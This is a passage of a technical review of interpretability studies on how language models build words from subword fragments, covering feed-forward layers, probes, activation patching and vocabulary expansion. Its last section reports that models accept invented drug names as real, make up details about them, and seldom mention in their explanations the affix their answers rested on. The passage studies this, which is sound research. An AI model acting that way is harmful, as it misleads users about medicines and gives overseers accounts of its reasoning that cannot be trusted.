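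The team tested whether a language model recalls an athlete's sport in this way. They isolated five feed-forward layers that could together identify the sport of 86% of a selected set of athletes with two-token names. If each neuron worked directly from the two tokens, the five layers could operate side by side, and one large layer could replace them. But performance fell when the team blocked later feed-forward layers from reading the output of earlier ones. The team also found that mostly different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan, whereas neurons that recognised his name should matter for every fact about him.

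They then measured how much of the combining took place in the neurons that wrote the answer. For a neuron's average activity $E$, they computed

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{other Jordans}) - E(\text{other Michaels}) + E(\text{neither})$$

The score is a neuron's output when both inputs are present, minus its output for each input alone, plus its output for neither. A neuron that only adds its inputs scores 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, and an AND gate scores 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. By this measure, the neurons that directly influenced the answer did a median of only 23% of the combining, and earlier layers had already done most of it.

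The team considered another explanation, in which early layers scramble the name so that Michael Jordan no longer resembles Michael Smith, and later layers look up the scrambled result. They found that the early layers do scramble names. If a layer processed the first name and surname separately, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. Most of the layers were 60–70% of the way from that result to one in which the swapped names were no closer than random names, compared with 20–40% for layers with shuffled weights.

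But these layers did more than scramble. A probe could partly predict an athlete's sport from early layers, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly with depth, and familiar names produced larger outputs than unfamiliar combinations. So both accounts failed in their pure form, and the team admitted that the remaining possibility, a mixture of the two, is very hard to disprove. Words may need fewer steps than athletes' names, since the model has to identify a word but not recall a fact about it.

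### Evidence for retrieval

Kaplan and colleagues proposed that the feed-forward layers hold a lexicon and that the model retrieves the word from it. They built on work by Geva and others, who in 2021 described a feed-forward layer as a memory made of keys and values. In a simplified form, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i f(k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Each neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines which inputs activate it, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. If a neuron's key matches the fragments of *unhappiness* and its value is a vector for that word, the neuron works like a dictionary entry.

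If the model retrieves words in this way, a feed-forward layer's output should resemble the word before the residual stream does. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 2-7B misspelled words and comparing each feed-forward layer's output with the input embeddings of all tokens. For about 70% of the words, the correctly spelled word was the closest match in at least one layer. The feed-forward outputs matched more of the words than the residual stream did, and the matches appeared a few layers earlier.

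To test whether the model needed these outputs, they then split words such as "eating" into a root and a suffix, identified which feed-forward outputs at the suffix resembled the whole word, and removed only those. On average, they removed outputs from about 5% of the layers, or one or two of the 32. After this, the residual stream came to match the whole word in 18% of cases, down from 85%. Removing the same number of outputs at random had little or no effect.

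That drop is less impressive than it looks, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same measure to choose which outputs to remove and to test the effect of removing them. They removed the outputs that pointed towards the word's embedding, then checked whether the total still pointed there. Some loss was almost certain, however the layers had produced those outputs.

Their other test used the model's answers instead. They split country names into two tokens and asked for the capital.

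| Condition | Correct capitals |
| --- | --- |
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Country name split | 88% |
| Split, random outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, outputs resembling the country removed | 41% |

Removing the outputs that resembled the country lowered performance far more than removing random outputs, which caused a 14-point drop. But the random outputs could come from any layer. If the outputs resembling the country tend to come from layers that matter more in general, part of the additional 33-point drop may be due to the layers rather than to the word. A control that removed random outputs from the same depths would settle this. The outputs resembling the country may also carry facts about it along with its identity.

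These experiments show that the layers write word-like vectors and that the model uses them, but not how the layers produce them. A layer that computed "eating" from "eat" and "ing" would also produce an output resembling "eating", and removing it would impair the model just as much.

### Evidence for gradual composition

Busigin and Pinter argue that the feed-forward layer computes the word by a continuous transformation. Much of their evidence comes from pairs that share the first fragment, such as fo|lder and fo|od, where patching the attention output had almost no effect. Patching the Layer 1 feed-forward output from the successful split into the failed one closed 53% of the gap in canonicity. The model's top prediction then matched the one for the intact source word in 26.8% of cases, up from 1.9%. Patching in an output from an unrelated word raised that figure only to 2.9%.

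So the Layer 1 output carries information specific to the word, but this doesn't show that the layer has combined the fragments. The two words differ in their last fragment, and the patch brings some information about "lder" to a position that holds "od". Even if the layer passed on only the identity of "lder", the patch might close part of the gap, because later layers could combine that identity with what attention had copied from "fo".

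The ablations leave a similar doubt. Replacing the Layer 1 feed-forward output with zeros at the last fragment lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest effect of any feed-forward layer. But removing the Layer 0 output did comparable damage, and at that stage almost no useful information has arrived from the earlier fragment, so most of that damage must come from losing what the layer does to the last fragment alone. Some of the Layer 1 damage may have the same cause. Google DeepMind's test on athletes' names would be more direct, since it measures what a layer adds for the combination beyond what it adds for each part.

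Beyond Layer 3, removing any single feed-forward output left canonicity above 0.93. This seems to conflict with the large effects that Kaplan and colleagues found, partly in later layers. The results could differ because Busigin and Pinter removed the same layer for every word, while Kaplan and colleagues chose the layers separately for each word. If the model completes different words at different depths, removing any one layer would harm only a few of them and barely change the average.

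To test whether the process is gradual, Busigin and Pinter multiplied the Layer 1 feed-forward output by a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. At the first fragment, this had almost no effect. At the last fragment, canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$, the normal strength, and then declined. They saw no threshold, plateau or step, and concluded that the model does not retrieve words as discrete entries.

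### What the smooth curve can exclude

The conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports, because multiplying an output changes its strength after the layer has already produced it. Imagine a layer that does nothing but look up a stored vector $v$ and add it to the residual stream $x$. Suppose that $x$ and $v$ are equally long and perpendicular, and that the vector of the intact word is $x + v$. The cosine similarity to the intact word is then

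$$\cos(x + \alpha v,\; x + v) = \frac{1 + \alpha}{\sqrt{2(1 + \alpha^2)}}$$

| $\alpha$ | Similarity to the intact word |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.86 |

This curve also rises smoothly to a peak at 1 and then declines, even though the imaginary layer looks up its whole vector in a table. The real curve reflects the effects of many more layers. It is also an average over many words, which would blur any sharp steps that occurred at different strengths for different words.

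The experiment is evidence against the idea that the output has no effect on later layers until it reaches a certain strength, after which they process the word as recognised. It provides much less evidence about what happens inside Layer 1. Testing that would require changing the layer's input gradually, for example by mixing the attention outputs for "po" and "err" in different proportions, and checking whether the output jumps from one word to the other. Even with a perfect store, the jump would not be completely abrupt, because the nonlinear function in Llama 2 is smooth.

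Nor are smoothness and storage opposites. A Hebbian memory, a classic model of learning named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, stores pairs of keys and values by adding them all into one matrix:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad W k_j = v_j \,(k_j \cdot k_j) + \sum_{i \ne j} v_i \,(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the second sum is zero and key $j$ returns exactly $v_j$. Because the matrix has no step or threshold, an input made of 0.7 of one key and 0.3 of another returns 0.7 of one value and 0.3 of the other.

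Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, argue that the feed-forward layers of transformers work on this principle. They give a formula for building, without any training, a layer that stores as many facts as information theory allows. Their construction shows that a smooth layer can store facts very well, but it doesn't show that Llama 2 stores words in one.

Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon rather than a strict dictionary. It combines several vectors to form a word and may hold the same word in more than one layer. Busigin and Pinter count this among the accounts that the smooth curve rules out, but the curve is at most evidence against all-or-nothing retrieval.

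### Models with a real lookup table

Some recent models include a component that is literally a lookup table. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called Engram. At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two and the last three tokens into row numbers in a very large table. The model reads those rows, multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1, and adds it to the residual stream. The gate depends on how well the retrieved vector fits the model's representation of the context.

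Engram combines discrete retrieval with a continuous gate. Its table always returns the same rows for the same tokens, and the gate controls how much of them reaches the residual stream. According to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026), the gates open for multi-token names and fixed phrases. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a similar component.

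Cheng and colleagues compared two 27-billion-parameter models that used the same amount of computation. Both divide their feed-forward layers into many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In one model, the researchers cut the experts from 72 to 55 and used the freed parameters for a table. At the last token of a name, the vectors in the fifth layer of the model with the table were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the model without it. The researchers infer that ordinary models spend their early layers rebuilding fixed patterns that a table could supply at once.

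The best position for the table fits the results of the patching experiments. A 12-layer model with a single table predicted best when the table was at Layer 2, and the benefit shrank as the table moved deeper. Layer 1 was slightly worse, probably because the gate had too little context there.

The table could not replace all of the model's computation, however. Cheng and colleagues varied how much of the model's spare capacity (the parameters it doesn't use for a given token) they gave to the table. Predictions were best when the table received 20–25% of that capacity, and worse with no table or a much larger one. These results show that stored entries can take over some of the work of the early layers, but not that an ordinary model does that work by looking entries up, since it may get the same result by a different method.

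### The same dispute in readers and models

Psycholinguists have had similar trouble telling storage from computation, partly because of Taft's recombination step. But morphemes help a reader more than arbitrary fragments help a model. A reader who knows "clean" and "-er" can work out "cleaner" from a general rule without having met it before. No general rule leads from "fo" and "lder" to the meaning of "folder", so the model must have learned something about that particular word and stored it somewhere in its weights. The open question is how the model retrieves it.

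Llama 2 is also unlikely to rely on a table indexed by exact token pairs, because it reassembles po|or well even though that split would rarely have appeared in its training data. The model may use something more general than the identity of the tokens, such as what it has learned about their spelling, and that part of the process does look like computation.

Among theories of reading, the closest parallel to feed-forward layers is probably the networks without stored morphemes, such as the one Davis and colleagues trained on Dutch. Feed-forward layers resemble these networks because of superposition, in which the same neurons help recognise many words and no single neuron has to contain an entry for any of them.

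The choice of words may also have affected both sets of results. Kaplan and colleagues ran their suffix ablations on words that divide into a root and "-ing", "-ion" or "-est", which a model could assemble largely by rule. Busigin and Pinter mostly split words at arbitrary points, where no such rule applies. Applying the same ablations to both kinds of split, while varying word and stem frequency separately as Taft did, would test whether a model relies more on stored words when the fragments have no meaning of their own.

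## Evidence for a vocabulary of whole words inside the model

If models hold an inner lexicon larger than their token vocabulary, the vector at the last fragment should depend on whether the fragments spell a real word. It should also be specific enough to identify the word, and perhaps to replace the fragments. Kaplan and colleagues tested these predictions mainly in Llama 2-7B.

### Telling words from nonwords

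The experiment used 10,000 English words that the tokenizer splits into two to four fragments, and an equal number of nonwords made by shuffling those fragments across words. Each fragment kept its usual position, so the "ing" of direct|ing could only end a nonword. A probe therefore couldn't succeed just by detecting a suffix in the wrong place.

The probe classified each vector by its four closest labelled examples. In the first few layers it did little better than chance. Accuracy at the last fragment rose steeply between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89% at layer 13. The test words were not among the labelled examples, so the vectors of real words must have something in common at that depth.

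The probe may be detecting only familiarity, since the fragments of a real word have often occurred together in the training text. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the test one fragment earlier, in words of at least three fragments. At the "h" of un|h|appiness, for example, the model has also received a common sequence, but not yet a complete word. Accuracy there was only 61%, and they concluded that the probe detects whole words. This control weakens the familiarity explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model has also received one fragment fewer at that point, which could itself lower accuracy. A harder test would use nonwords in which every neighbouring pair of fragments is common in real words.

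The experiment resembles a lexical decision task, but the probe needs thousands of labelled examples and a human participant doesn't. A participant also uses the distinction between words and nonwords to answer, while the probe shows only that the distinction is present in the vectors. The probe's errors look similar to readers' difficulties, though. Readers are slower to recognise rare words and to reject nonwords that contain a real word, such as "desker". The probe misclassified some rare or complex words, such as "Unitarianism", as nonwords, and some nonwords, such as "nonwith", as words.

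Kaplan and colleagues also tried nonwords that look plausible to people, taken from a database built for psycholinguistic experiments. The probe separated these from real words more easily than it separated the shuffled nonwords, which they take as a sign that the shuffled ones were a demanding test. But nonwords with plausible spelling may still split into fragments that real words seldom contain, and the probe could be detecting those fragments. The result therefore doesn't show that the same nonwords are difficult for the model and for readers.

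### Recovering the word from one vector

A probe can distinguish words from nonwords without identifying any of the words. To test whether the vector encodes which word it is, Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words from Wikipedia articles and split them at random into two to five fragments. They then compared the vector at the last fragment with the input embeddings of all the tokens. At layer 15, the closest embedding was that of the intact word in more than 80% of cases, and 93.2% of the words matched in at least one layer.

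For words that the tokenizer always splits, the researchers used the repetition prompt instead. When a vector from layers 5 to 7 replaced the word in the prompt, Llama 2-7B wrote out the correct word 64% of the time. For 77.4% of the words, it succeeded with a vector from at least one layer.

The two methods peak at different depths, and neither peak marks where the model recognises the word. In Busigin and Pinter's patching experiments, the vector at the end of a two-fragment word already held most of the necessary information by Layer 2, but it may not resemble an input embedding until many layers later. In the repetition test, the second run can complete processing that the first run only started.

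A successful repetition also doesn't prove that the vector represents a word. The vector at "appiness" might only contain a list of the three fragments, which the second run could copy out. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) raises this problem more generally. For some tasks used to evaluate decoding methods, a model can answer just as well from the original text, without any internal vectors. Repeating a word seems to be such a task, because a model that receives the fragments as text can copy them. Running the same test on shuffled nonwords would help. If the model repeated "quadruropic" as reliably as "unhappiness", the test would be measuring memory for fragments.

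### Why a failure to decode doesn't prove absence

Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the 22.6% of words they never recovered might be missing from the inner lexicon. But 6.8% of the words they split artificially also never matched at any layer, even though the model can represent these words, since each has its own embedding. The repetition test would miss a word whose information is spread over several positions, or one that the model replaces with a synonym, because it reads only the last fragment and requires the exact word.

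The model can also fail to follow the prompt. Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, applied the method to 14 languages and several models. It generally worked better in larger models of the Qwen3.5 family, but less well than expected in the 4-billion-parameter model. In a sample of that model's outputs in Gujarati and Odia, they found that it often started to reason or wrote unrelated text instead of repeating the word. Only about 65% of its outputs followed the requested format, compared with nearly 90% for the 2-billion-parameter model. Mehta and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive, but it suggests that some words seem to be missing because the model didn't follow the instruction.

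Differences between kinds of text may be more informative than individual failures. When Kaplan and colleagues selected words to add to the vocabulary, they could decode 72.9% of those from Wikipedia, 58.3% from biomedical abstracts and 16.0% from Arabic Wikipedia. They suggest the model stores few Arabic words. That is plausible for a model trained mostly on English, but Arabic words also tend to need more fragments, and a word counts as decoded only if the model writes every fragment correctly.

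### Erasure of the fragments

Feucht and colleagues looked for a different sign of whole words, the fading of information about earlier fragments at the end of a word. Their probes became less accurate there at identifying both the last fragment and the earlier ones. Accuracy also dropped at the end of names such as "Star Wars", but much less at the first and middle tokens of a name, so the drop is unlikely to come from training the probes on too few names.

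The erasure result is some evidence that the vector doesn't just carry a list of fragments. The model can still write the fragments out in the repetition test, so the information must survive in some form. The vector may identify the whole word, and the model may produce the spelling from that. However, the repetition test works best at Layers 5 to 7, where the erasure may still be incomplete, so the two results don't establish whether the vector carries a list of fragments or identifies the whole word.

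Feucht and colleagues then used erasure to search for vocabulary items. For a candidate sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, they compute

$$\psi = \frac{1}{2n+1}\left(\delta(q,0) + \sum_{t=p}^{q}\sum_{i=-2}^{-1} s(t,i)\,\delta(t,i)\right)$$

Here $\delta(t,i)$ measures forgetting as the drop, between Layer 1 and Layer 9, in the probability that a probe reading position $t$ gives to the correct token at position $t+i$. The sign $s(t,i)$ is +1 if that token belongs to the candidate sequence and −1 if it comes before the sequence. A candidate scores highly if these probabilities drop for its own tokens but not for the tokens before it.

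The negative sign keeps part of a word from scoring higher than the whole word. Suppose the model reads Cal|g|ary and the drops, which are invented for this example, are as follows.

| Vector read | Token to name | Drop | Sign for Cal\|g\|ary | Sign for g\|ary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ary | ary | 0.8 | + | + |
| ary | g | 0.7 | + | + |
| ary | Cal | 0.6 | + | − |
| g | Cal | 0.2 | + | − |

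If all other drops are zero, the whole name scores 2.3/7 ≈ 0.33, while g|ary scores 0.7/5 = 0.14. An algorithm scores every possible sequence in a document and keeps the best one. It then repeatedly keeps the next best sequence that doesn't overlap any already kept, until it has covered the text.

In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2-7B that occurred more than once. Of these, 44.9% were multi-token words or names, such as "northernmost" and "Czech Republic". Others were incomplete, such as "enn State", presumably part of "Penn State". For Llama 3-8B, the method found about 900 sequences in the same articles, and only 5% were multi-token words or names. Many were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists". Feucht and colleagues point out that Llama 3 has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary, so more words are already single tokens and its implicit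 vocabulary may consist of larger units.

For Llama 2, the list contained only 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles, while the repetition test recovered 77.4% of the words it tested. Part of the gap must come from the requirement that a sequence occur more than once, since many words in 500 articles appear only once. There is also no authoritative list to check the results against, so a high score for "by per capita income" could mean that the model treats it as a unit or that the method made a mistake. Erasure therefore seems more useful for finding some of the units a model forms than for estimating how many it has.

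### Adding assembled words to the vocabulary

Kaplan and colleagues tested the assembled vectors by adding them to the model's vocabulary as new entries. For each word they could decode, they used the vector from the earliest layer at which decoding worked. Because vectors from the middle of the network have a different format from input embeddings, the researchers learned a rotation from one to the other, using the model's existing tokens as examples. A second rotation gave each word a row in the unembedding, which allows the model to write the word as a single token. They then trained two correction matrices on 20 million tokens and left the rest of the model unchanged.

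For comparison, they built entries by averaging the embeddings of each word's fragments. These entries received the same training, so any difference between the methods comes from the starting vectors. The table gives the share of correct next-token predictions.

| Text and words tested | Original model | Averaged fragments | Assembled vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia, added words, new token only | – | 7.1% | 17.1% |
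| Wikipedia, added words, new token or old first fragment | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| Wikipedia, all words | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Biomedical, added words, new token only | – | 12.3% | 18.0% |
| Biomedical, added words, new token or old first fragment | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| Biomedical, all words | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
| Arabic, added words, new token only | – | 11.7% | 40.2% |
| Arabic, added words, new token or old first fragment | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |
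| Arabic, all words | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

With assembled vectors, overall accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original, even though the model was given thousands of words in a form it had never received before. Averaging the fragments' vectors did much worse, especially in Arabic, so the assembled vectors must contain something useful that the average lacks. This is better evidence for word-like vectors than the repetition test, because the model has to use the new entry to predict other text, not just to spell the word.

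The model was less reliable at producing the new tokens. In the Wikipedia text, it predicted the new token for 17.1% of the added words and the first fragment of the old spelling for another 11.3%. The original model's 32.2% isn't quite comparable, because that model only had to predict the first fragment, and "un" is easier to predict than "unhappiness". The Arabic result looks much better, but it covers only about 700 words, all frequent in the test text and all successfully decoded beforehand.

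Mehta and colleagues tried the same method on languages that tokenizers handle poorly. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, their main model, an Odia text takes almost ten times as many tokens as its English equivalent. They also found that models assemble parts of words before whole words. In L|ay|la, the position of "ay" yielded "Lay" at the first layer, and the last fragment yielded "Layla" at the fifth. Their own method adds these partial words to the vocabulary along with whole words. The table gives accuracy on a reading comprehension test.

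| Language | Tokens relative to English | Original model | Whole words added | Whole and partial words added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 90.6% | 89.7% | 89.9% |
| Serbian | 2.4 | 90.2% | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| Hindi | 4.5 | 80.9% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Gujarati | 6.8 | 79.6% | 75.0% | 68.9% |
| Burmese | 9.0 | 76.0% | 72.8% | 61.6% |
| Odia | 9.8 | 81.9% | 73.0% | 63.0% |

Adding whole words lowered accuracy by up to 9 points in these languages, and adding partial words lowered it by up to 19. On an easier test, identifying the topic of a sentence, adding whole words did not lower accuracy in Gujarati and Burmese. So the new entries seem to preserve the gist of a text better than the detail that reading comprehension requires. Partial words may be worse because a fragment like "Lay" means little by itself and occurs in many unrelated words, each of which would supply a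 different vector.

Some of the loss may come from the rest of the model, which learned to work with fragments. *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a much larger training run, in which developers first trained only the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens. This recovered most of the loss from changing the vocabulary, but they had to train the whole model to recover the rest. A drop in accuracy with a frozen model is therefore weak evidence that the assembled vector represents the word poorly.

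Mehta and colleagues also found that assembled vectors were better starting points than averages for most languages in non-Latin scripts, in several cases by about 20 points. But averages did best for languages in the Latin script, which differs from the English results of Kaplan and colleagues, though the models and tests were different. The Latin-script result suggests that in some models the fragments' own vectors already supply much of what a new entry needs.

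### Three patterns across six models

Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, measured directly how closely a word resembles the sum of its fragments. They used 3,432 English words that six models can all represent either as one token or as two. For "limit", they ran the model on "li" and "mit" separately, added the two vectors at each layer, and compared the sum with the vector for the intact word. The sums may have the right arrangement but point in different directions, so they first looked for the best rotation $W$:

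$$W^{*} = \arg\min_{W}\ \lVert WX - Y \rVert$$

The matrix $X$ holds the sums of the fragment vectors, and $Y$ holds the vectors of the intact words. The rotation $W$ was fitted on 2,745 words and tested on the other 687 by counting how often the rotated sum was closest to the correct word. Adding the fragments worked better than multiplying them or taking their difference in every model, but the models fell into distinct groups.

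| Models | Fragments processed separately | Fragments processed together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 | Close match in all layers | Similar pattern, somewhat closer |
| Falcon, Qwen2.5 | Good match early, weaker in later layers | Later layers improve |
| Llama 3, Llama 3.1 | Moderate match at the embeddings, then almost none | Close match in the middle layers |

The same groups appeared in versions of the models without instruction tuning, so the differences must arise in the original training. They also appeared when Peng and colleagues trained a probe to predict a word's length from the summed vectors, with Llama losing this information fastest. But in all six models, a probe could use the sum to distinguish simple roots, such as "progress", from words with several morphemes, such as "prepared". The sum can therefore carry information about the intact word even when the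 two don't match, although an ending such as "ed" would reveal much of this information by itself.

Words with several morphemes also matched their sums better than simple roots did, as expected if their meaning comes partly from their parts. But Peng and colleagues chose the cuts at random from those the vocabularies allowed, so "numeric" could become n|umeric as well as numer|ic. Words with several morphemes also tend to be longer, and longer fragments reveal more of a word wherever the cut falls, which may explain some of the difference.

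Peng and colleagues interpret the groups as different strategies for composing words, and suggest that Llama may rely more on memorisation. The experiment can't establish this, because in its main version the researchers added the fragments' vectors themselves and the model never received the fragments together. When the models did receive them together, the sums for the Llama models also matched the intact words. This match doesn't show that the models add fragments, because the last fragment's vector may already represent the whole word before the researchers add the first fragment's vector to it.

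These results are compatible with the two-step sequence that Busigin and Pinter found in all twelve models they tested. Gemma 2-2B and Llama 2-7B completed both steps at the same layers, while Peng and colleagues found larger or later models from the same two families at opposite extremes. Models may follow the same steps in the same order but arrange the resulting vectors differently. Busigin and Pinter acknowledge that a model could represent a split word well in a form that their similarity score would count as a partial failure.

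We can therefore be fairly confident about the sequence of operations by which transformers in general assemble words, but not yet about the form of the result. Most of the detailed evidence for an inner lexicon comes from Llama 2-7B. Kaplan and colleagues found similar trends in Llama 3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B, but none of their four models belongs to the groups in which separately processed fragments add up well. In models from those groups, such as Gemma 2 or Qwen2.5, a vector that passes the same tests might come more from the word's fragments and less from anything stored for the whole word.

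## When a model takes a word's meaning from its affix

If a model gives a definite meaning to a word that nobody has ever used, that meaning must come from the word's parts or from the rest of the prompt. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used invented drug names to find out how much of language models' apparent knowledge of medicines comes from the endings of drug names.

Drug names suit this purpose because their endings are meant to indicate the type of drug. The World Health Organization standardises many of these endings, so "-cillin" indicates a penicillin antibiotic, such as "ampicillin", and "-ciclib" a type of cancer drug. Ordinary English suffixes are much less reliable. For example, "corner" ends in "-er" but doesn't mean a person or thing that does something. A doctor who read "dimicillin" would also guess that it was an antibiotic, but would probably notice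 that the name was unfamiliar.

### Invented drugs

Mo and colleagues took 653 drug names from the American Medical Association's list of affixes, one for each affix. They matched each real name with a fake one that had an invented stem and the real affix ("dimicillin"), and with a nonsense word whose stem and affix were both invented ("dimiglimto"). They searched the web to check that none of the fake names belonged to a real medicine.

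Ten models then answered two kinds of question. In the multiple-choice task, the prompt was "What is dimicillin?" and the options were the definition that fits the affix, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". In the open task, the question was whether the drug was effective and appropriate for treating a particular condition. Another language model labeled each answer by whether it treated the drug as real, and its labels matched human labels on 92% of 300 test cases.

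Models chose the affix's definition more often for fake drugs than for nonsense words, and were also more likely to treat fake drugs as real. In the multiple-choice task, the effect was stronger in larger models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, than in models with 7 billion parameters. In the open task, it was strongest in two medical models, which often accepted the nonsense words too. Models could accept even "tablecillin" as a medicine, although "table" is a familiar word unrelated to drugs. Prompting the models to reason before answering made them more cautious, but also made them reject slightly more real drugs.

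The open question is somewhat leading because it mentions a medical condition and presupposes that the drug exists. But models also tended to accept the fake drugs as real when asked only "What is dimicillin?", so the names' endings must account for at least part of the effect.

It is less clear how many affixes work this way. Mo and colleagues tested each affix with ten invented stems in two models. They say in the main text that few affixes produced the effect consistently, but in the appendix they describe consistent effects as widespread. In both places, they list inhibitors, such as the PARP inhibitors used to treat cancer, among the strongest cases.

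### Separating the affix from the whole name

A model asked about a real drug could get the correct answer from the affix, the stem or knowledge of that particular name. To separate these sources, Mo and colleagues replaced the stem, the affix or both with invented strings and recorded the probability of the target answer each time. The probabilities in this table are made up to illustrate the method.

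| Stem | Affix | Example | Symbol | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| real | real | ampicillin | $p_{RR}$ | 0.9 |
| invented | real | dimicillin | $p_{NR}$ | 0.7 |
| real | invented | ampiglimto | $p_{RN}$ | 0.2 |
| invented | invented | dimiglimto | $p_{NN}$ | 0.1 |

The difference between the first and last rows, 0.8, is the total effect of the real name. Three scores divide it up:

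$$\text{affix} = \frac{p_{NR} - p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}} = \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 0.75$$

$$\text{stem} = \frac{p_{RN} - p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}} = \frac{0.1}{0.8} = 0.125$$

$$\text{holistic} = \frac{p_{RR} - p_{NR} - p_{RN} + p_{NN}}{p_{RR} - p_{NN}} = \frac{0.1}{0.8} = 0.125$$

The scores always add up to 1. The holistic score measures what the two real parts contribute together beyond what each contributes alone. Its numerator is the same sum that Google DeepMind's team calculated for "Michael Jordan". For each drug, Mo and colleagues averaged the scores over ten sets of invented parts.

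They put a drug in the "no signal" category if its real name didn't reliably raise the probability by more than 0.1 over the nonsense name. Otherwise, the highest score determined the category if it was at least 0.1 above the next highest. The drug in the example would count as affix-dependent. The calculation requires access to a model's probabilities, so they applied it to three open models of about 7 billion parameters: OLMo 3, Qwen2.5, and Meditron3, a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on medicine. The table shows how the 653 drugs divide among the categories.

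| Model and task | Affix | Holistic | Stem | Mixed | No signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3, multiple choice | 120 | 115 | 11 | 23 | 384 |
| OLMo 3, open | 80 | 172 | 34 | 33 | 334 |
| Qwen2.5, multiple choice | 206 | 157 | 9 | 31 | 250 |
| Qwen2.5, open | 110 | 187 | 60 | 38 | 258 |
| Meditron3, multiple choice | 204 | 152 | 9 | 46 | 242 |
| Meditron3, open | 39 | 97 | 23 | 20 | 474 |

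Among the drugs that showed a signal, about half depended mainly on the affix in the multiple-choice task and about a quarter in the open task. This makes sense because an affix identifies a class of drugs but often doesn't show whether a particular member treats a given condition.

"No signal" can mean different things for different models. OLMo 3 gave the correct definition the highest probability for only 24% of the 384 drugs in the first row, about the same as guessing among four options. Meditron3 shows no signal for many drugs in the open task because it accepts almost any name, so a real name makes little difference.

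In the other categories, a high affix score shows that the affix is enough to answer the question, but the model may also store a lot of information about the individual drug. A model that stored every detail of ampicillin could still have an affix score near 1 if "-cillin" alone were enough to choose the definition.

A high holistic score also doesn't prove that the model has stored the whole name. Suppose the stem and the affix are independent clues, each of which multiplies the odds of the right answer by 11, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.01 when it sees the nonsense name. Either clue alone raises the probability to 0.1, and both together raise it to 0.55. The holistic score is then (0.55 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.01) / 0.54, or about 0.67, even though the model has only combined two clues.

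### Confused drugs and missing explanations

Some of OLMo 3's errors are consistent with relying on a drug name's ending. Antazoline is an antihistamine, but the model described it as a drug that constricts blood vessels, as naphazoline does. Antazoline's affix score was 2.27, and a score above 1 means that invented names with the same ending generally got a higher probability than the real drug did. The model also credited seliciclib with the targets and clinical trials of other drugs in "-ciclib". Minocycline and zolpidem had high holistic scores, and Mo and colleagues found no such confusion in the model's answers about them. Four examples can't establish a general pattern, but across all the drugs in the open task, each of the three models treated holistic drugs as real more often than affix-dependent ones. The rates were 70% for holistic drugs and 59% for affix-dependent ones in OLMo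 3, and 85% and 82% in Qwen2.5.

Models can also give details about a drug that doesn't exist. The researchers checked 70 answers that treated a fake drug as real. In 22 of them, every claim was true of some real drug, and another 33 mixed such claims with invented ones. The models often presented the fake name as another name for a real medicine.

The models relied on the ending, but their explanations seldom mentioned it. Mo and colleagues asked the models to explain their multiple-choice answers for 70 real drugs from the affix-dependent group and 70 fake drugs with the same affixes.

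| Model | Real drugs: chose the affix's definition | Of these, mentioned the affix | Fake drugs: chose the affix's definition | Of these, mentioned the affix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 | 56 | 3 | 26 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 | 51 | 3 | 41 | 8 |
| Meditron3 | 65 | 1 | 42 | 2 |

Fake drugs are a better test of a model's explanations than real ones, because the affix is the only informative part of a fake name. With a real drug, the model may also remember the drug itself, so an explanation that leaves out the affix isn't necessarily misleading. OLMo 3 mentioned the affix for nearly half of the fake drugs it defined, but Meditron3 almost never did. When the models accepted a fake drug in an open answer, they showed any sign of uncertainty in only 34% of answers for Meditron3, 27% for OLMo 3 and 2% for Gemini 3 Flash. A reader usually couldn't tell whether an answer was a guess based on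 the affix or a remembered fact.

### Where the affix takes effect, and when the model learns it

Mo and colleagues used activation patching to locate the effect. They ran OLMo 3 on a fake drug name with a real affix, copied the vector from one layer and position into a run on the nonsense name, and measured how much the probability of the affix's answer rose. They used 168 sets of names, covering 56 affixes, in which all four versions had the same number of tokens.

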